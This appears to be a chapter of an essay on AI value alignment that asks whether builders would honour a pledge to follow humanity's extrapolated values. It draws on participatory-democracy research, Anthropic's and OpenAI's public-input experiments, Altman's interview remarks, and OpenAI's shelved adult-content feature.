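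Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, followed up 571 proposals from 39 local participatory exercises in three Spanish regions. They used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what had happened at least three years later, and counted a proposal as implemented only if the authority had acted on it. Authorities had fully implemented 35% of the proposals. They had changed or only partly carried out about half of the rest, and had rejected or never acted on the other half.

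A statistical model then estimated how a proposal's chances depended on its features:

| Feature of the proposal | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Governing politicians and officials both fully agreed with it | 46% |
| One or both had doubts or disagreed | 17% |
| It fitted the authority's existing practice | 42% |
| It challenged existing practice | 26% |
| It came from participatory budgeting | 51% |
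| It came from another kind of exercise | 30% |

A proposal was therefore almost three times as likely to survive intact if the people in charge already agreed with it. They fully agreed with 78% of the proposals, which makes the overall record look better than a real test of deference would. The 17% may be too high an estimate of how often proposals that authorities dislike survive intact, since that group includes lukewarm support as well as opposition. It may also be too low, because the interviewees were looking back, and officials may have remembered opposing whatever they ended up rejecting.

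Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, did best. Font and colleagues point out that the authority has usually set the money aside before residents choose, and that residents often help oversee the spending. This fits the earlier argument about time inconsistency, because the authority has less left to decide after residents have chosen. Features of the town, such as its size, wealth or experience with public participation, made no detectable difference.

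The public seems to want firmer promises than governments make. According to the OECD, an authority has to respond to a citizens' assembly's recommendations and explain its decisions, but doesn't have to accept them. Yet DemNext, a group that promotes such assemblies, reports that in a 2021 survey in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, 55% to 71% of people thought governments should be obliged to carry out the assemblies' recommendations. Many people may likewise expect an AI builder's pledge to be binding.

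### What politicians can do that builders can't

A government can accept 146 of 149 proposals, soften some of those, and amend the law later if it has made a mistake. This flexibility leads to cherry-picking, but it also makes an unwelcome answer less frightening to accept. Under Yudkowsky's rules, builders must run the whole result or stop. They may find it harder than Macron did to accept the parts they hate, and they can't undo the result once they run it.

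Politicians also have a better excuse than builders for refusing. A president or a parliament can say that millions of people voted for them, whereas a lottery chose the assembly's members. This gives force to Thorarensen's concern about bypassing elected representatives. Builders have no such mandate, and a CEV is supposed to take account of everyone alive. But a builder might argue that no real person had ever agreed to the extrapolated result. An assembly's members can at least explain in public how they changed their minds, while Yudkowsky thinks a CEV shouldn't show people its reasoning.

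Elections did little to enforce these results, though facing elections should be the biggest difference between politicians and AI builders. In Iceland, two-thirds of voters backed the draft constitution, and about half a year later the two opposition parties that had resisted it formed the next government. Macron won a second term in 2022. Voters in both countries had many other concerns, so these election wins don't show that they approved of what had happened, but they do suggest that people can care about a fair procedure and still not punish the politicians who set its answer aside. Builders who no longer needed anyone's vote, money or labour would have even less to fear from doing the same.

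## What have AI companies done when other people's values contradicted theirs?

AI companies still need customers, investors and staff, so their record shows how builders treat other people's values while those people can still put pressure on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public how an AI should behave. Sam Altman has described the morality of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in terms that resemble an impartiality pledge.

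The stakes were low compared with compulsory uploading. The longest dispute was over whether a chatbot should write erotica for adults. The companies also collected people's present opinions, which may differ greatly from their extrapolated volitions.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, with a method called Constitutional AI. A grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Anthropic's employees chose the principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, describe a growing consensus that developers shouldn't be the only people who decide how language models behave.

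Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an alternative that the company tried with an outside partner, the Collective Intelligence Project. They invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average person voted on 34 statements, or about 3% of the total.

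Polis found two groups of voters with different patterns of opinion. A statement entered the public constitution only if enough people in both groups agreed with it, which is a rough version of coherence using today's opinions. Among the statements that failed, one would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The same rule would have kept both sides of Yudkowsky and Rovner's argument about liberty out of the constitution.

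Unlike a CEV, a chatbot can't easily leave things alone where people disagree, because it has to respond somehow when a user asks about taxes or gun control. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from the company, and compared their answers to survey questions with those of Americans. Both models' answers were closer to those of self-described liberals than to those of conservatives, by a small but statistically significant margin. The public's constitution hadn't removed the slant, which probably came from something else the two models shared. The builders of a CEV could likewise influence its result through parts of the machine they hadn't consulted humanity about.

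Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project also made many choices about the consultation itself, and Anthropic is unusually frank about them. They surveyed Americans because that seemed a manageable first step. They admitted only people who said they had recently talked and read about generative AI, because in pilot runs other people had written confused or irrelevant statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, among other things, which left 275.

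The team merged similar statements to get a list about as long as Anthropic's own constitution, which had only 58 principles. An idea many people had proposed could therefore end up with no more weight than one proposed by a single person. The team debated whether to keep the duplicates, which might have represented majority opinion better, and wasn't sure afterwards that it had chosen correctly.

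None of this looks like an attempt by the organisers to get the result they wanted, but it gave them plenty of opportunity to do so. Anthropic published the data from before and after the clean-up, so outsiders can at least see what the team removed.

The team also had to change its training method after an unwelcome result. When a user typed only "hey", early versions of the models apologised for their previous harmful responses. The team traced this to the mix of training data and gave harmlessness less weight. The versions that used the company's own constitution had the same flaw, so the team could attribute it to the training method without judging the public's values. A team that disliked the result of a CEV would have a much stronger case that it had found a bug if it could make a similar comparison.

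After the repair, people found the public's model as helpful and harmless as the company's. The two did equally well on tests of language and maths, and the public's model showed less bias on a test of stereotypes about disability and eight other social dimensions. So Anthropic could apparently have adopted the public's principles without making its model much worse. But it presented the work as research and did not promise to use the public's constitution in Claude.

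The exercise therefore gives little evidence about how Anthropic would treat an answer it found abhorrent. Only about half the concepts and values in the two constitutions overlapped, but many of the differences weren't contradictions. For example, the public wanted the AI to give balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation, and to adapt to people with disabilities. An engineer is unlikely to refuse either on grounds of conscience.

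### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI's consultation two years later was more closely tied to its products. The company publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, to judge answers to sensitive questions. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

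The participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, the participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have produced 50%, so the agreement is substantial but less impressive than it sounds. The figure may also be too high, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences and admits that this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Where the Spec is vague, the model may have favoured whatever people tend to like, which would make people seem to agree with the Spec more than they do.

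Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, partly by reading the explanations and partly by using a reasoning model to look for patterns. The company then reviewed the proposals internally.

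OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a firm that sells AI services, describes what happened to three of them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same outcomes.

| Subject of the proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Adopted a clearer rule that allows it for any politician, party or topic | The old wording left room for doubt |
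| More political content tailored to particular people | Declined | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and better safeguards |

The adopted rule clarifies something OpenAI already allowed, and it still forbids content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The other two proposals would have required the company's products to do something new. This resembles what happened in the Spanish towns, where proposals were far more likely to survive intact if the authorities already agreed with them. However, these three proposals are far too few to establish a pattern by themselves.

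OpenAI was open about keeping the final decision. It said it was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially those it sets for its whole platform, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it invests in public feedback such as collective alignment to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. That is a large claim for a survey of a thousand people that, like Iceland's referendum, was only advisory.

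### An argument from what people would want

OpenAI had a good reason not to follow its participants on every point, because they had judged each answer in isolation. Someone comparing four replies to a request for erotica might not consider whether children could get access or whether lonely users could become dependent on the chatbot. A political message written for one voter may look harmless even though a million such messages could distort an election. OpenAI's reviewers considered these wider effects and whether its models could reliably tell what a user intended.

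The participants said they wanted one thing, but the company suspected that they hadn't considered everything that mattered, which amounts to a claim about their extrapolated volition. The company was treating them a little like Fred when he asks for the wrong box. When one person does this to another, Yudkowsky's test is whether the other person still disagrees after hearing the argument.

OpenAI could have applied that test by telling participants about the risks of political targeting and asking them to rank the answers again. The company acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with the participants, and that asking people directly would be the only way to learn what they thought of a general rule. It also calls for methods that would give people more context and more time to deliberate. OpenAI could evidently have reached participants again, since 685 of them came back for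 a later study, but in that study they judged new answers rather than the proposed rules.

OpenAI could reasonably have refused to provide tailored political content even if participants had heard the arguments and still wanted it. Political manipulation can harm people who never asked for the message, much as the cruelty in the "selfish bastards" case harms people who had no say. But OpenAI would then have known that it was overruling a considered opinion. As it is, nobody knows whether it corrected a mistake that participants would have recognised or overrode a real difference in values.

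### Adding up the answers

In the later study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a team at OpenAI tried to find out why people preferred some answers to others. The original participants had also rated and written criteria for a good answer to each question. After cleaning the data, the team had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. It published a full set, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a short set with at most four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt.

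The short set is close in spirit to coherence. In one example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the AI to state a clear moral objection but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold him. The short set includes neither wish, but under it the AI would warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women in leadership, and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should moralise can apparently still agree on much of what it should tell him.

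Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short set often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants. It leaves out views that conflict with more popular ones. That is tolerable in a dataset, because anyone can still read the full set, but an AI acting only on the short set would have no record of the omitted views.

The full set raises the same problem as the meat-eaters and animal-rights activists: how to weigh the strength of people's views against the number who hold them. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. To score an answer, the team multiplied a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. Criteria that more people rated therefore get more weight, but each extra person adds less than the one before.

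Suppose 16 people rate one criterion and give it an average of 5, while a single person writes another criterion and gives it 10. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the two criteria count equally. Other rules would have given very different results:

| How the number of people counts | 16 people, average rating 5 | 1 person, rating 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 10 |
| As a fourth root | 10 | 10 |
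| In full | 80 | 10 |

The case is plausible because participants never saw one another's written criteria, so each criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. The researchers don't claim to have found the best formula, and they published the data partly so that others could try different ones. If builders of a CEV had to choose a formula, that technical choice could determine whether a passionate minority wins, and few outsiders would notice it.

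The team also tested how well the scores predicted the preferences of 982 people on 140 of the prompts. Individuals comparing two answers preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, with about 75% accuracy. People disagree with one another, so no single score could have predicted everyone's preferences, and the answers were often variations on the same text. Still, predicting which chatbot replies people would like today is much easier than extrapolating their volitions.

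Each published example includes a note that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. That is a sensible caution for a research dataset, but it also means OpenAI hasn't committed to any of the criteria.

### Altman's weighted average

Altman went further than his company's researchers in a September 2025 interview. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him who had decided what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong. Altman answered that the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and then had to make some decisions. He thought ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, which would change over time. He saw his role as making sure ChatGPT accurately reflected people's preferences.

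Altman also said that "there's plenty of things that ChatGPT allows that I personally would disagree with", although he gave no example at that point. If he meant it, he has already accepted some answers he dislikes, which is an important part of what a builder promises in an impartiality pledge. But allowing users to do something is easier than having an AI do it to everyone, and the team is horrified by compulsory uploading because it is compulsory.

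His weighted average also differs from CEV because it would reflect people's current moral views, including mistakes they might drop if they knew more. For now, it would reflect only the views of OpenAI's users, with the rest of humanity to be added later.

Averages also work badly for moral questions on which people hold opposite views. Carlson asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. Altman replied that individual users should be free to hold that view, and that the AI shouldn't call them immoral or stupid for it. He added that he should also be allowed to keep his own moral views, some of which the average African would find problematic.

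This is a decent case for tolerance, but it doesn't answer the question. Carlson had asked what the AI itself would favour if it reflected humanity, and Altman described what its users could believe. A chatbot can often avoid the problem by adapting to each user, but a superintelligence that had to settle a dispute for everybody could not.

Altman ran into similar trouble over suicide. He first agreed that ChatGPT was against it. Carlson then raised countries where assisted dying is legal, and Altman said he could imagine the chatbot telling a terminally ill person there about that option. When Carlson pressed him further, he suggested that ChatGPT shouldn't be for or against things at all. He said he was thinking on the spot and reserved the right to change his mind, so it would be unfair to hold him to every word. But the exchange shows that a company that promises to reflect other people's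 values soon needs rules for whose values count where.

Altman also set limits. He didn't think it was in society's interest for ChatGPT to help people make biological weapons, even if a curious biologist had harmless reasons for asking. Most of humanity would presumably agree, so this limit barely weakens his promise.

Altman's power over everything else is more significant. When Carlson asked who had made the moral decisions, Altman named himself as the person to hold accountable, because he or the board could overrule those decisions. Fortune's account of the interview (2025) similarly describes a code that philosophers informed but Altman and the board ultimately decided. Altman conceded that getting the balance perfectly right was impossible.

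His position therefore resembles a pledge with a veto, but he kept more power than a Last Judge, who can only veto. Someone who can overrule a decision about what ChatGPT permits can also choose what replaces it. OpenAI probably needs this power for a chatbot, because it has to fix its mistakes somehow, and hundreds of millions of people would lose access if it switched ChatGPT off whenever a rule seemed wrong.

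Some evidence suggests that other people's views do change the rules. Altman said that in many cases OpenAI had thought a restriction was an easy decision until users pointed out that it also blocked something important. Those users corrected a mistake about what a rule would do, so OpenAI could accept their objections without giving up any of its values. These cases don't show what OpenAI would do if it understood the users' objections and still disagreed.

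### The promise of an adult mode

The dispute about erotica lasted long enough to show what happened to a preference that the public and OpenAI seemed to share. According to OwnYourAI, a large share of the participants in OpenAI's survey had supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had also intended to allow it, and had deferred it only until it could do so responsibly.

In August 2025 Altman told a podcast that he was proud of how little OpenAI got distracted by ways to boost growth, and gave a "sex bot avatar" as an example of something it hadn't added. In October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) contrasts these statements in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. They can be reconciled, since a company can refuse to design a product around sex and still let adults ask for erotica, but Altman's tone had changed.

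The investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, were among those who objected. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and worried about psychological damage to young adults. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He said it would still forbid content that harmed others and would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently, but did not want to be paternalistic towards everyone else.

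OpenAI deferred to one group over another. It couldn't have satisfied both the adults who wanted erotica and the people who thought nobody should offer it. Altman's principle of treating adults like adults favours the first group, much as Rovner's libertarianism would. The principle is itself a moral position, even though it leaves users more choice than the alternative.

OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and later postponed it again. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said that other improvements were a higher priority for more users and that the company still believed in treating adults like adults.

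In late March the company shelved the feature indefinitely, saying it first wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives other reasons. When engineers trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The system for estimating users' ages was also wrong about 10% of the time. If it misjudged adults and minors equally often, it would have treated about 100,000 of every million teenage users as adults.

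OpenAI's advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the work suited OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with little upside. The investors' objection may have been the decisive one, according to The Next Web.

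Several of these reasons would have persuaded a builder who sincerely wanted to follow the public. A model that produces illegal material when adults ask for something legal is faulty, and participants who favoured erotica for consenting adults hadn't asked for a system that let children in. The survey hadn't covered these problems. On this reading, the company was waiting for a version of the feature that its participants would want.

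But the investors' objection has nothing to do with what the public would want on reflection. If that objection was decisive, OpenAI set aside a popular preference because it threatened the company's reputation and offered too little revenue. Outsiders can't reliably tell which reason mattered most, and insiders may disagree. Within a month, OpenAI changed its explanation from other priorities to the need for research.

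The Next Web sees the retreat as a sign that lawsuits, investors and internal dissent are starting to act as a corrective. That seems right, and it supports the idea that builders behave differently while they need other people. But the people they need are a small and unusual part of humanity. An investor who threatens to withhold money or an engineer who threatens to resign has a say that a thousand survey participants don't. Their influence may well have protected teenagers in this case, but it could just as easily stop a company from doing something that nearly everyone else would want.

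By September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI could delay the feature this long without anyone there rejecting the principle of treating adults like adults. The delay also did the company little harm, because it can add erotica to ChatGPT in one update and remove it in the next. The team that foresees compulsory uploading couldn't try out the result and then undo it. If it kept postponing the launch while praising humanity's right to decide, it would be using its veto without admitting it.
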